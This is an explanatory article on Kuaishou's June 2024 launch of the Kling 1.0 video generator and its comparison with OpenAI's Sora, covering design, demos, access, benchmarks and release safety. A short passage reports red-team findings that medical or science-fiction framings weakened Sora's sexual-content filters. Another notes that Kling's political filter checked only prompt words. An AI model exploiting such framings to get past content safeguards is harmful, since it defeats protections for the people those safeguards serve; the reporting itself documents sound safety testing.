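# Kuaishou's launch of the Kling 1.0 video model in June 2024 and its comparison with OpenAI's Sora

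## What Kuaishou announced in June 2024 and who could use it

Kling is a text-to-video model, an AI system that generates a video clip from a written description, or prompt. Kuaishou, a Beijing company that runs one of China's largest short-video apps, unveiled it on 6 June 2024 and said it could make high-definition clips of up to two minutes. Journalists immediately compared it with Sora, a text-to-video model that the American company OpenAI had shown in February 2024 but had not released. The first generation of Kling is now called Kling 1.0.

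### Kuaishou and the Sora preview

Kuaishou's app had about 400 million daily users in mid-2024, according to VentureBeat's *What you need to know about Kling, the AI video generator*. That put it second in China to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which had 600 million. Kuaishou had already released a large language model, KwaiYii, and an image generator, KeTu (Kolors in English). TechNode reported that the company's yearly spending on research and development rose from 2.9 billion yuan in 2019 to 12.3 billion in 2023.

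OpenAI had presented its own model, Sora, on 15 February 2024. On the web page introducing it, *Sora*, the company said that clips could be up to one minute long and that it would give access to red teamers, who probe a model for harms and risks, and to a number of visual artists, designers and filmmakers. Everyone else could watch demo videos that OpenAI had chosen and published. This version, the Sora preview, is distinct from the product that OpenAI opened to paying subscribers in December 2024.

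In June, the general public still had no access to Sora, although five filmmakers were about to premiere shorts made with it at the Tribeca Film Festival, according to Tom's Guide's *Forget Sora — Kling is a killer new AI video model* (2024). The article attributed the delay to OpenAI's work to prevent misuse and said the company also needed to make the model faster and cheaper.

### The announcement and the name

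Kuaishou unveiled Kling on a Thursday, and Caixin's *Kuaishou Unveils a Rival to Sora That Produces Video From Text* (2024) reported it the next morning. An English press release followed on 10 June, which is probably why some reference works give that day as the launch date. In it Kuaishou (2024) listed clips of up to two minutes, 30 frames per second, a resolution of up to 1080p (1,920 by 1,080 pixels in widescreen), and several aspect ratios (picture shapes, such as widescreen or upright). OpenAI had already described 1080p output in both widescreen and upright formats for Sora, so on paper Kling's clearest advance was its maximum clip length, which was twice Sora's one minute.

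In the English version of its announcement, Kuaishou said that Kling's videos "closely mimic" the motion and physics of the real world. In the Chinese version, *快手自研視頻生成大模型「可靈」開放測試* (2024), it went further, calling them hard to tell apart from filmed footage.

All these figures were maximums, and the first users got much less. A research note by Liu Xin of the brokerage Huachuang Securities, published on 8 June as Wallstreetcn's *Chinese version of Sora* (2024), praised the model at length but mentioned in parentheses that some functions were not yet open to outside testers. Users could at first make only five-second clips, and resolution was also limited. As late as September 2024, The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported 1080p output as a new feature of the next version, Kling 1.5.

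The model launched in June without the label "1.0", which first appeared in late July, when Kuaishou opened what it called version 1.0 of the platform worldwide. In September, the company published sample clips labelled "KLING 1.0" and "KLING 1.5" to show the improvement. By November, the service was calling itself Kling AI and using "Kling V1.0" in its own releases. Kuaishou upgraded the underlying model at least twice in July, so a clip from mid-June and a clip from August may both count as Kling 1.0 without coming from quite the same system.

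### How Kling works, as Kuaishou described it

Two minutes of 1080p video at 30 frames per second contain 3,600 frames of about two million pixels each, or about 7.5 billion pixels in total. Working on the pixels directly would take far too much computation, so Kling's first component is a compressor called a 3D variational autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses the input into a much smaller set of numbers, the latent representation, and the decoder rebuilds the input from it. "Variational" means that the pair is trained so that the latent representations form a smooth space, from which a generator can draw new examples. "3D" means that the autoencoder compresses over time as well as over height and width, which saves a lot of data because neighbouring frames are mostly the same.

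The second component, a diffusion transformer, generates the compressed video. During training, the developers add random noise to compressed videos, and the network learns to predict the clean version, guided by a text description. To make a new clip, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the user's prompt, until a compressed video remains. The decoder then turns this into pixels. The network that makes the predictions is a transformer, the same type of neural network that underlies large language models.

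A transformer relates the parts of its input through an operation called attention, which calculates how relevant each part is to every other. Kuaishou said that Kling used full attention, which directly links every patch in every frame. A method that needs less computation first relates the patches within each frame, then relates each patch to those at the same position in other frames. With *T* frames of *N* patches each, this split method needs roughly *TN*² + *NT*² comparisons, while full attention needs (*TN*)². For ten frames of a hundred patches, that is 110,000 comparisons against a million. Full attention should help with fast movement, where an object's position changes greatly from one frame to the next, and Kuaishou named rapidly moving objects, drastic scene changes and complex human movements as the model's strengths.

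By the same formula, long clips are hard to generate because the number of comparisons grows much faster than the length. A two-minute clip is 24 times as long as a five-second one, but under plain full attention it needs 24², or 576, times as many comparisons. Kuaishou called its version "computationally efficient" but did not explain what made it efficient.

Sora works in much the same way. OpenAI's technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), describes a network that compresses video in both time and space. The system then divides the compressed video into "spacetime patches", small blocks that each cover part of the picture over a short stretch of time. A diffusion transformer learns to predict clean patches from noisy ones, and a decoder converts its output back to pixels. Both companies also trained on videos in a range of shapes instead of cropping them all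 to one format. OpenAI gave more detail about how it handled language. It trained a separate model to write highly descriptive captions for its training videos and used GPT, its language model, to expand users' short prompts into long ones.

Kuaishou did not need inside knowledge of Sora to use a similar design, because William Peebles, who later worked on Sora, and Saining Xie had published the diffusion transformer in 2023. The similarity is weak evidence that the two models are equally good, since quality depends heavily on details that neither company disclosed. OpenAI said its report left out model and implementation details. In the press release that introduced Kling, Kuaishou gave the size of its language model, 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but not the size of Kling. Neither company disclosed how much computing power went into its model, although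 OpenAI reported that Sora's samples improved markedly as training compute grew.

Kuaishou also disclosed little about Kling's training data. The journalist Zeyi Yang (2024), in *China Report*, an MIT Technology Review newsletter, pointed out that the videos uploaded by Kuaishou's hundreds of millions of users could give Kling an advantage over Sora, but it is not known whether Kuaishou used them. The company told Yang that it trained Kling on "publicly available data from the global internet" and did not elaborate. Yang noted that OpenAI had been no more specific about Sora. In July, a member of Kuaishou's model team told TechNode that staff could not disclose the data, but indicated that it was open source.

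### The demo videos

Kuaishou's website showed clips alongside its claims. The main clip demonstrating video length was a two-minute view from a train, with the prompt "Train ride with different landscapes seen through the window." Another, about a minute and a half long, followed a small boy cycling through a garden as the season changed from autumn to winter, spring and summer.

The Decoder's *KLING is the latest AI video generator that could rival OpenAI's Sora* (2024) found the boy fairly consistent from start to finish, but suspected that the changing scenery might explain how the clip could be so long. It said it would have been more impressive to see him ride in circles round the same garden. The objection is a good one, because long clips tend to fail when something that should stay the same drifts, or comes back different after leaving the picture. OpenAI had written that Sora could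 "often, though not always" keep people and objects intact after they left the frame. Kling's two long demo videos hardly tested that ability, since a landscape passing a train window never has to come back and a garden that changes with the seasons is supposed to look different a few seconds later. Kuaishou's press release also didn't specify whether such a clip came from a single run of the model or from several runs joined end to end.

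Kuaishou used other clips to support its claim that Kling simulates the physical world. In the one that drew the most comment, a boy bites into a cheeseburger and the burger gets smaller. According to the Huachuang note, the marks on the burger also matched the position of the bite. OpenAI had used almost the same case to illustrate Sora's weaknesses, saying that a person might bite a cookie and leave no bite mark. Its technical report did give the example of a man leaving bite marks in a burger, as something Sora could "sometimes" do. Kuaishou's clip therefore showed Kling succeeding at something OpenAI had said Sora did unreliably. It could not show how often Kling succeeded, because Kuaishou chose the clips and could leave out failures. The writer at Tom's Guide wondered whether Kuaishou had faked the burger video, but the article offers no support for this suspicion beyond the clip's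 realism.

Clips of a man eating noodles, a knife cutting an onion and milk pouring into a glass of coffee also showed one object acting on another and changing it. The Decoder observed that the noodle and onion clips lasted only a few seconds, too short to tell how well the supposed simulation would hold up. Among the demo videos that reviewers described, the clips with interacting objects were all short, and little had to stay fixed in the long ones.

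Kuaishou used a clip of a cat driving a car through a busy city to show what it called conceptual combination, putting together things that the model is unlikely to have seen together in training. A clip of an astronaut running on the moon showed large, fast body movement, and Huachuang's analyst judged the steps and shadows to be right.

Kuaishou also advertised a tool that makes the person in a full-body photograph dance, which depends on reconstructing the face and body in three dimensions. VentureBeat, relying on an answer from the AI search engine Perplexity, described the 3D variational autoencoder as the part that does this reconstruction. But Kuaishou's own press release describes the autoencoder as the video compressor and does not mention the dancing tool.

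### Who could use it, and when

Kuaishou began taking applications for access on the day it unveiled the model, through KuaiYing, its video-editing app for users in China. To get access, Yang had to download the app, sign up with a Chinese phone number, join a waitlist and then fill in a form that circulated in Kuaishou's user feedback groups. The model rejected prompts written entirely in English but accepted them if they included one or two Chinese words. For people abroad, VentureBeat reported a workaround from Justine Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, who had registered with a disposable phone number but was not sure she could recommend it.

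Within weeks of the launch, during the June computer vision conference CVPR, Kuaishou added image-to-video generation, which animates a still picture, and video extension, which continues a finished clip from its end. By extending a clip repeatedly, users could reach about three minutes, longer than the two minutes Kuaishou had advertised for a single generation.

On 6 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Kuaishou launched a web version and raised the maximum length of a single text-to-video generation to ten seconds. It also added a higher-quality mode, camera controls and the option to set a clip's first and last frames. Free users could make three ten-second videos a day, but still needed a Chinese phone number to register. TechNode, reporting from the conference, described Kling as invitation-only, so the web version does not seem to have ended the waitlist.

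Kuaishou opened Kling to users worldwide on 24 July, and they now needed only an email address. In a release dated the next day, Kuaishou (2024) said that each user would get 66 free credits a day, enough for about six videos, and introduced paid plans in mainland China at 66, 266 and 666 yuan a month. The opening strained the service. A five-second clip could take 15 minutes or more, according to Digital Trends' *This new AI video generator just completely outdid Sora* (2024), whereas Yang had waited about three minutes per clip in June.

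The only figures on demand come from Kuaishou. In early July, its *快手大模型首次集体亮相 用AI重塑内容与商业生态* (2024), the release that followed the Shanghai conference, reported more than 500,000 applicants and seven million generated videos. By 25 July, more than one million people had applied. Kuaishou had admitted more than 300,000 of them before the general opening, which left roughly seven in ten still waiting when the queue ended. Those admitted used the model heavily. Even if all 300,000 had already had access in early July, seven million videos would come to about 23 per person.

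## Three judgements of Kling against the unreleased Sora

In June 2024, journalists, newsletter writers and early users disagreed about how Kling compared with Sora. Many thought Kling had matched or passed Sora, others thought Sora was still ahead, and a few thought nobody could yet compare the two fairly. None of them reported having access to both models. They judged Sora by the clips that OpenAI and its invited artists had published, and Kling by Kuaishou's demo videos, users' posts on X and, in a few cases, their own first tries.

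### The case that Kling had caught up

The enthusiasm began on X, where Rowan Cheung, who writes the newsletter The Rundown AI, posted on launch day, 6 June, that a Chinese video generator had arrived "before we got access to Sora". The same day, the account Angry Tom posted ten "wild examples", starting with a man eating noodles. The AI Reverie's *Kuaishou's Kling AI* reprinted Cheung's post on 8 June with "Sora Killer" in the headline, and on 9 June Min Choi wrote that Kling was "breaking the Internet while OpenAI Sora is sleeping".

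Much of the press coverage drew on these posts. nss magazine's *How Kling beat Sora in the AI race* embedded both Angry Tom's and Min Choi's, but offered little evidence that Kling had won beyond Kling's longer maximum video length. *Video generator*, from the German technology site heise online, judged Kling's quality equal to Sora's and cited "various posts on social media" as evidence. It added that Sora's videos look unrealistic after about ten seconds, but gave no source. The agreement between outlets is weaker evidence than it seems because several of them were looking at the same few clips.

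Ryan Morrison, AI editor of Tom's Guide, praised Kling's photorealism above all in his article *Forget Sora* and wrote that one clip of a parrot was hard to tell from the real thing. He had often tested other models on pouring liquid, which most struggle to show, and thought Kling had got it right in at least one clip. A few days later, in a second Tom's Guide article, *7 new Kling videos just dropped*, he judged Kling "as good if not better" than what OpenAI had shown of Sora. The clips in that article support his verdict only weakly. By his own account, two did not quite follow their prompts, and existing models could already produce the camera movement in one of those. Others were short films that users had assembled from many shots.

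Mohit Pandey of Analytics India Magazine, in *Chinese Sora Alternative Blows Everyone's Mind*, called Kling's videos "even better than Sora in many cases". His example was the noodle clip, which he compared with a notorious 2023 video of the actor Will Smith eating, made with an older model from ModelScope. *China's new Sora rival is here* (Cheung, 2024) and DailyAI's *Chinese text-to-video generator Kling released to rival Sora* (2024) mentioned the same video, and the DailyAI article also praised a clip for its natural fingers, teeth and mouth movements. Eating is a hard test because the food has to change shape and disappear while hands and mouth move around it. But the comparison with the Will Smith video shows how much the whole field improved in a year, not how Kling compares with Sora. The burger clip is better evidence, because OpenAI had admitted that Sora didn't reliably produce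 bite marks.

Length was the simplest argument for Kling, since Kuaishou claimed two minutes and OpenAI one. Most writers repeated Kuaishou's figure as fact, and TechRadar's *The TikTok of AI video?* said early testers were making two-minute clips at 1080p, when they were limited to five seconds. A few writers were more critical of the long clips. DailyAI noticed the day after the launch that these were mostly scenery, and ETCentric, an entertainment-technology news site, found them "rather repetitive".

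The last argument was about availability rather than how the videos looked. On 10 June, The AI Daily Brief's *Sora Has Serious Competition in KLING* (2024) acknowledged that people might debate whether Kling's videos were quite as good as Sora's, but argued that being available "makes all the difference in the world". The technology writer Michael Spencer (2024) put it more sharply in *What is Kling AI?*: "Sora already arrived, and it's made in China". The argument has some force because outsiders could try Kling and publish its failures, whereas everything they knew of Sora came from OpenAI or from people OpenAI had chosen.

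Whether Kling's earlier release shows greater technical ability depends on why OpenAI had not yet released Sora. If OpenAI was holding Sora back mainly for safety, as Morrison believed, the release dates reflect the two companies' policies as much as their models. But speed and cost were obstacles too. *Actually using SORA* (2024), from the visual-effects site fxguide, reports that a clip generally took 10 to 20 minutes to generate, according to filmmakers who used Sora that spring. A model that is too slow or expensive to offer to the public lags in that practical respect, even if its pictures are good.

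### The case that Sora was still ahead

Chris McKay, founder of the AI news site Maginative, also thought Kling was the most advanced text-to-video model from China so far. But he concluded in *Kuaishou Unveils Kling* that Sora "still holds the crown", citing its realism, detail, subtle changes in facial expression, lighting and the coherence of whole scenes. Viewers can check these qualities in the published clips, although McKay did not compare particular clips side by side.

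He also inferred that Sora seemed to have a deeper understanding of the world. The clips support this much larger claim less well, because a model can learn to make convincing pictures without learning the physical rules behind them. Experts including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had already objected when OpenAI described Sora as a "world simulator", according to The Decoder's *Impressive KLING AI video generator now available internationally* (2024).

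Some people who had used Kling also preferred the look of Sora's videos. One was an unnamed Chinese tester who had just gained access to Kling and ran several of OpenAI's prompts through it and through Dream Machine, a model that the Californian company Luma AI released about a week after Kling. In Tencent Cloud's post *当下最强视频生成模型Sora、可灵AI、Dream Machine对比*, the tester wrote that Sora was without doubt the strongest, judging by the videos alone. But the tester also called it a "futures product", one that people hear about long before they can have it, and a "seller's show", which on Chinese shopping sites means the flattering pictures in a listing as opposed to buyers' own photographs. The tester credited Kling with a better grasp of the physical world than Dream Machine because the burger in its video lost a piece when bitten. The tester also warned that impressions from so few videos might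 be one-sided.

Guizang, an AI artist in Beijing who uses only that online name, had compiled a series of direct comparisons between the two models. He told Yang that Kling was weaker in aesthetics, such as composition and colour grading, but that this was not a big issue and its developers could fix it quickly. He considered simulating physics and natural environments the core capability of a video model, and he thought Kling did this well. He could therefore accept much of what McKay said about Sora's pictures without thinking Kling was far behind. The two differ partly over what a video model is for. A filmmaker may care most about light and faces, while someone interested in the underlying technology may care more about whether a burger still shows a bite mark after someone bites it.

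The Neuron's *AI Videos*, a newsletter issue from about 13 June, ranked Kling above the models of the American company Runway but "a notch below Sora". It based this on two "Balloon Man" videos, one from Kling and one from Sora. The Sora video was *Air Head*, a short film by the Toronto group shy kids about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. ETCentric reported that Kuaishou had released its own version.

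This is a poor basis for comparing the models, because in *Air Head* The Neuron was judging the work of three filmmakers as well as Sora's output. Patrick Cederberg, who handled the film's post-production, told fxguide that the team generated the footage at 480p and enlarged it with other software. They then stabilised much of it, graded the colour and adjusted the speed of many clips, which Sora had for some reason produced in slow motion. Sora sometimes drew a face on the balloon or made it the wrong colour, and the team corrected this by hand. OpenAI disclosed in *Sora first impressions* that the artists had edited their videos and were free to modify what Sora generated.

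The February demo videos are better evidence. OpenAI stated on its launch page that Sora had generated every video there directly and that nobody had edited them. That rules out repairs like those shy kids made, but OpenAI could still have generated many clips and published only the good ones.

### The case against ranking them

Yang made this objection most clearly, in the newsletter of 18 June. Yang had published Kling's results for several of OpenAI's own prompts, including a woman walking through Tokyo and a cat running through a garden, but warned that it was "not really fair" to compare them with Sora's demos. OpenAI had hand-picked its clips, and they were probably better than average. Yang's were first attempts, and the prompts rarely included keywords such as "8k, photorealism", which users add to improve the picture.

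Suppose that a video model produces an excellent clip in one attempt out of ten. A developer who makes 30 attempts can expect three excellent clips and publish only those. A user who publishes a first attempt has a 10% chance of showing an excellent clip. Anyone comparing their published clips would probably conclude that the developer had a much better model, even though both used the same one.

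Viewers cannot infer Sora's quality from the published clips without knowing how many attempts OpenAI made, a number its launch page did not give. The expected number of excellent clips is *np*, where *n* is the number of attempts and *p* is the chance that each succeeds. Even a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts yields three excellent clips on average if its developer makes 60 attempts.

Cederberg guessed that shy kids, who were early users of Sora, generated about 300 times as much footage as they used, though he said his maths was bad. He also spoke of "hundreds" of clips of 10 to 20 seconds each for about 90 seconds of finished film, which suggests a lower ratio. Two hundred 10-second clips would come to about 22 times the final length, and even 900 20-second clips would come to only 200 times. Filmmakers also drop good shots that do not suit the story, so the ratio does not measure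 how often Sora failed. Cederberg estimated to fxguide that Sora carried out a request for a camera pan about six times in ten. He compared getting actions to happen at the right moment to playing a slot machine.

Comparing Yang's first attempts with OpenAI's demos probably made Kling look worse than it was, but a thread of the best clips on X could make it look better. TechRadar thought that the clips on X suggested a model at least as capable as Sora, but cautioned that they were "cherry-picked" and made with some help from editing apps. Thousands of people were trying Kling and posting their favourite results, and accounts with large followings then chose from those posts. Kuaishou had counted seven million videos by early July, so if only one in a thousand was spectacular, there would still be 7,000 to share.

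OpenAI's launch page for Sora included five clips with their faults labelled, among them wolf pups that appear from nowhere and a plastic chair that doesn't behave like a rigid object. For Kling, Yang pointed readers to a Chinese open-source community's collection, which contained "all kinds of failures" as well as impressive results. Readers can see from such collections how a model fails, but they can't tell how often it does.

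A selected clip proves that a model can produce such a result at least once. If both companies showed their best work and Sora's best clips look better than Kling's, that is some evidence about what each model can achieve. But the comparison is fair only if the companies made similar numbers of attempts and chose clips by similar standards, and nobody outside them knew whether they had. It also leaves out reliability, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to wait or pay for each attempt.

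The three camps disagreed, or lacked the evidence to agree, on whether Kling could make the two-minute clips that Kuaishou advertised, when its first users were getting five seconds; which model did better on the same prompts; and whether releasing a model first counts as being ahead if a rival has chosen to hold its own back.

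## What tests showed about Kling and Sora

### Length

Kling's first users could make five-second clips at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels), while Kuaishou advertised two-minute clips at 1080p. With both at 30 frames per second, the advertised clip would contain about 54 times as many pixels, because it is 24 times as long and each frame has 2.25 times as many pixels. *The Dawn of Video Generation* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Tencent's AI Lab, lists Kling 1.0's output as 153 frames at 720p, almost the same as the 150 frames in a five-second clip at that rate.

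In July 2024 Kuaishou raised the limit for a single generation to ten seconds, and longer clips required video extension. According to Digital Trends, each extension added 4.5 seconds to a five-second clip, so a user needed 26 of them to reach two minutes. Each extension is a new run of the model, and users can discard results they dislike and try again, so a long clip depends on the user's patience as well as on the model. 杨宸 (Yang Chen) reported in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* that Kling 4.0, which Kuaishou's Kling subsidiary unveiled in September 2026, still makes at most 30 seconds in a single generation and reaches two minutes only by repeated extension.

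This doesn't prove that Kuaishou faked its two-minute train ride, since the company may have had a slower or more expensive version that it never offered to the public. Errors could also explain why a company might show long clips but not sell them. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University who studies AI and media, told Zeyi Yang that longer videos are more likely to contain hallucinations or inconsistencies. Suppose that each second of video has a 2% chance of a visible fault, independently of the others. About 90% of five-second clips would then be clean, but only 9% of two-minute clips. A developer could expect to get a clean two-minute demo in about 11 attempts, while most users who tried once would get a faulty clip. The 2% is invented and real faults aren't independent, but the example shows how a demo can be genuine even if users can't reliably get the same result.

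Kuaishou could settle the matter by saying whether the train video was a single generation and how many attempts it took. An outsider with access to the same settings could also try a harder prompt, in which a person leaves the frame and comes back a minute later.

Five seconds was enough for some purposes. Shen said that Chinese short-video platforms often judge a video by how many people watch past the first three or five seconds. He expected the technology to affect short videos more than films.

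### Quality on the same prompts

Zeyi Yang gave Kling three prompts from OpenAI's Sora demos: a snowy Tokyo street, a stylish woman walking through neon-lit Tokyo, and a cat darting through a garden. A fourth prompt, for an astronaut riding a horse in space, recalled a well-known image from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Yang published the first result for each prompt. Each video took about three minutes to generate. All four stayed fairly close to their prompts, and the physics seemed right. Yang singled out the camera movement, the ruffling leaves and the way the horse and rider turned to show the Earth behind them.

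The clips also had obvious faults. They looked blurry and grainy despite being nominally 720p, and Kling sometimes failed to follow a major request. When Yang prompted it to show what society would look like once anyone could generate videos quickly, the resulting video had impressive hands but didn't address the question.

Demo videos are hard to interpret because they are hand-picked. First-attempt clips avoid this problem, but four are too few to measure a model's reliability. A model that follows its prompt only 47% of the time would still succeed all four times in about one test out of 20.

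Pierrick Chevallier, who posts about AI on X, had already published comparisons of Kling and Sora using OpenAI's prompts on 9 June. The Taiwanese website KOC reviewed six of them and found that Sora's pictures were sharper and that Kling did not fully follow the prompts. One prompt asked for tiny red pandas running around a bamboo forest in a petri dish, and Kling produced black-and-white giant pandas. This was a clear error, although translation may have contributed, since Kling needed at least some Chinese in its prompts and the usual Chinese name for a red panda literally means "small panda". KOC's complaint that Kling's space man wore no spacesuit is weaker, because the prompt mentioned a knitted motorcycle helmet but no suit. Chevallier had chosen which comparisons to post, and KOC itself thought it might be unfair to judge Kling against OpenAI's official videos.

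Yang also reported that the artist Guizang found Kling good at physics but weaker in composition and colour. Yang did not report how many clips Guizang had compared or how many attempts he made. Guizang had expected a quick fix, and on 25 July Kuaishou announced an upgraded model that it said had better composition, colour and overall appearance. At its July event in Shanghai, Kuaishou warned users that Kling did not respond well to numbers and advised them to use simple words and sentences, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou's text-to-video model Kling introduces new short video generation feature* (2024).

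Zeng and colleagues ran a much larger test that autumn. They gave 13 models more than 700 prompts, some with images, and published over 8,000 clips. They generated each clip once rather than picking the best of several, except when testing how much repeated attempts varied. They tested Kling 1.0 but postponed testing Sora because they could see only the videos OpenAI had released. They gave no numerical scores because they thought existing measures often failed to match human preferences.

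Their study is therefore better evidence about Kling's strengths and weaknesses than about its rank. When they asked models to animate a picture of a person, Kling 1.0 followed the instructions reliably, and the light changed plausibly as the person walked towards the camera. They rated Kling 1.5, Runway's Gen-3 and a model from the Chinese company MiniMax best overall at making video from text. The gap between Kling 1.0 and 1.5 may look larger than it was, because they mostly ran 1.0 in its faster "high-efficiency" mode and 1.5 in its high-performance mode.

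The closed-source models had trouble with breaking glass, inflating balloons and ball games. They also had trouble keeping a person recognisable for ten seconds or more, which supports Shen's point about length. Results from the same prompt varied widely, so a single pair of clips is weak evidence of which model is better.

The closest thing to a numerical comparison comes from VBench, an automatic benchmark that scores clips on 16 measures. Seven concern visual quality and movement, such as whether a subject keeps its appearance and whether the picture flickers. The other nine concern how well a clip matches its prompt, for example in its objects, colours and actions. According to *M4V* (2025), a paper on more efficient video generation, the total score weights the first group four times as heavily as the second.

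VBench's own team generated and scored the clips for both models, but neither entry covers the version that people were comparing in June 2024. The Kling entry covers the high-performance mode of July 2024, which the first users did not have. The Sora entry dates from January 2025 and so covers the product that OpenAI released in December 2024, not the earlier preview.

| VBench measure | Kling, July 2024 | Sora, January 2025 |
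|---|---|---|
| Total | 81.85% | 84.28% |
| Quality | 83.39% | 85.51% |
| Match with the prompt | 75.68% | 79.35% |
| Dynamic degree | 46.94% | 79.91% |
| Subject consistency | 98.33% | 96.23% |
| Motion smoothness | 99.40% | 98.74% |
| Aesthetic quality | 61.21% | 63.46% |
| Colour | 89.90% | 80.11% |

Sora leads by 2.4 points overall, mostly because of dynamic degree, the share of clips with substantial movement. VBench gives this measure half the weight of any other quality measure, but the difference is large enough to account for about 2.0 of the 2.4 points. Kling did slightly better on consistency and smoothness, which are easier to achieve when less is moving. Kling's low score for dynamic degree casts doubt on Kuaishou's claim that large movements were one of the model's strengths. The colour score measures whether objects have the colours the prompt asked for, so Kling's lead there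 does not contradict Guizang's criticism of its colour grading.

The 2.4-point gap between Kling and Sora is also smaller than the gap between VBench's two entries for Open-Sora 2.0, an open-source model. Both entries date from March 2025. One scored 81.71%, just below the 2024 Kling, and the other 84.34%, just above Sora. The main difference between them was again dynamic degree, which rose from 21% to 71%. The total score is therefore weak evidence that viewers would see a large difference in quality between Kling and Sora. The paper *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) nevertheless used VBench to argue that the model had almost closed the gap with Sora.

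Two models given the same prompt may also end up working from different text. *VBench-2.0* (2025), which introduced a successor to the benchmark, found that rewriting prompts in more detail improved the videos of three models, including Kling 1.6, but not those of Sora. It suggested that Sora might already rewrite prompts internally, which OpenAI had described doing in February 2024. This rewriting is part of the product customers pay for, but it makes the underlying video models harder to compare.

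A convincing test would ask people to compare many unselected clips from each model without knowing which model made each clip. Only OpenAI could still supply new clips from the Sora preview. But VBench links to the clips behind its scores, so researchers could use them to run such a blind comparison between the July 2024 version of Kling and the January 2025 version of Sora.

### Safety and the timing of release

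OpenAI gave safety and cost as reasons for holding Sora back. In February 2024 it promised several safety steps before release, including a tool to detect Sora's videos, a filter for prompts and checks on the frames of every video. In March its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said OpenAI would not release anything it wasn't confident about when it came to global elections (Hetzner, 2024, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*). She also said that Sora was "much, much more expensive" than DALL-E, and that OpenAI had first concentrated on capability and would now work on making the model cheap and easy to use.

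On 31 October a Reddit user asked whether computing power or safety was delaying Sora. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, said both were, and that the company also still needed to "perfect the model", according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while*.

Reported generation times do not show that Sora was more expensive to run than Kling. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says lack of compute is delaying the company's products* (TechCrunch, 2024) cites a report by The Information that Sora's preview took more than ten minutes to make a one-minute clip, or more than ten seconds of processing per second of video. Yang's Kling clips took about 36 seconds per second of video, but those waits may have included time in a queue. Neither company disclosed how many chips it used for each clip.

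OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), published with the product in December, reports that outside testers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 outputs. They found, for instance, that medical or science-fiction settings could weaken the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added more protections. In OpenAI's own evaluation, its filters stopped 97.59% of roughly 200 attempts to make nude or suggestive content, so about five got through.

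Testers had examined a version of Sora without the product's safeguards in early 2024, but the main round of testing started in September, three months after Kling's launch. So in June, OpenAI probably did not have a finished product that only needed safety approval. The release on 9 December came five weeks after the American election, which fits Murati's concern, but OpenAI also released a new and much faster version, which fits the cost explanation. Separating the two explanations would require internal records of when OpenAI considered Sora safe enough and when it could afford to offer it.

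Kuaishou disclosed far less about safety than OpenAI did. Its June press release described Kling's design and how to apply for access but did not mention safety testing, and the company does not appear to have published anything like OpenAI's system card for Kling 1.0. It may still have tested the model. Chinese rules require a security assessment for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to a filing guide from the Guangzhou city government. The guide doesn't mention Kling, and it is unclear how the rules applied to a test open only to approved applicants.

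Kling had a political filter. When it opened worldwide on 24 July, TechCrunch tried prompts about democracy in China, President Xi Jinping and the Tiananmen Square protests, and got only a nonspecific error message. The filter seemed to check the words of the prompt and not the video, according to TechCrunch's *A new Chinese video-generating model appears to be censoring politically sensitive topics* (2024). Digital Trends and Digital Watch's *China's new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship* carried similar reports, but Digital Trends relied on TechCrunch's test, so its article is not independent confirmation. The test shows that Kuaishou had built controls on what Kling could make, but not how well the company guarded against fake videos of real people, one of OpenAI's main concerns.

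### The Sora product of December 2024

OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) described Sora Turbo, the new version released in December, as "significantly faster" than the preview. In a live demonstration, it made four ten-second videos in 72 seconds, according to KrASIA's *OpenAI's Sora is finally here with a Turbo version to boot*. OpenAI's announcement did not compare the picture quality of the two versions, so reviews of Sora Turbo cannot show how good the preview was.

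Sora Turbo's maximum clip length was 20 seconds, a third of the minute that OpenAI had advertised in February. Only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could make clips that long at 1080p. *OpenAI reveals new video generator Sora Turbo* (2024) reported that the $20 Plus plan stopped at five seconds for 720p video. Kling's first users had been offered the same length and resolution six months earlier. Both companies had advertised much longer clips than they first let ordinary users make.

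OpenAI said that the released version of Sora "often generates unrealistic physics" and struggled with complex actions over long durations. Early reviewers found similar problems. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee found that Sora had serious trouble with legs, with the front and rear ones swapping places, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI finally releases Sora to select users*. The programmer Simon Willison published his first attempt, a video of a pelican riding a bicycle in which the bird changes direction halfway through. He didn't consider this a major problem because he thought OpenAI had designed Sora for editing and remixing clips, not for getting a usable video from one prompt.

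By then, Kuaishou had released newer versions of Kling, so later rankings compare Sora with those. VBench gives Kling 1.6 a total score of 83.40%, less than a point below Sora. *Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations* (2025), however, ranked Kling 1.6 first, Kling 1.5 second and Sora third. The models had to animate a picture of a scene so that a robot could copy the action, and Sora often changed the layout or the objects. In the four examples with published scores, Sora's clips matched the written command slightly better on average, at 0.229 against 0.215 for Kling 1.6. But Kling kept the subject closer to the original picture, at 0.98 against 0.90, which matters more when a robot has to handle the real object.

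## What the launch showed about Chinese video generation

Sora's unveiling in February 2024 worried many people in China's AI industry. According to *Sora's Surge* (Shan, 2024), users of the Chinese social network Weibo were debating within a week whether Sora had again widened the gap between Chinese and American AI. In late May, 15 days before Kuaishou unveiled Kling, Caixin's *China's Dwindling AI Chip Stockpile Leaves Little Room for Sora Copycats* (2024) reported that most Chinese firms saw little business case for competing, given the cost and the country's shrinking stock of advanced chips. It also reported that industry insiders doubted Chinese start-ups could replicate Sora.

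Kuaishou was a large company rather than a start-up, so the launch did not quite refute the insiders. But commentators soon drew broader conclusions from the launch about how far behind China was, whether its companies could do more than follow OpenAI, and whether owning a video platform gave them an advantage.

### Whether the gap had shrunk to months

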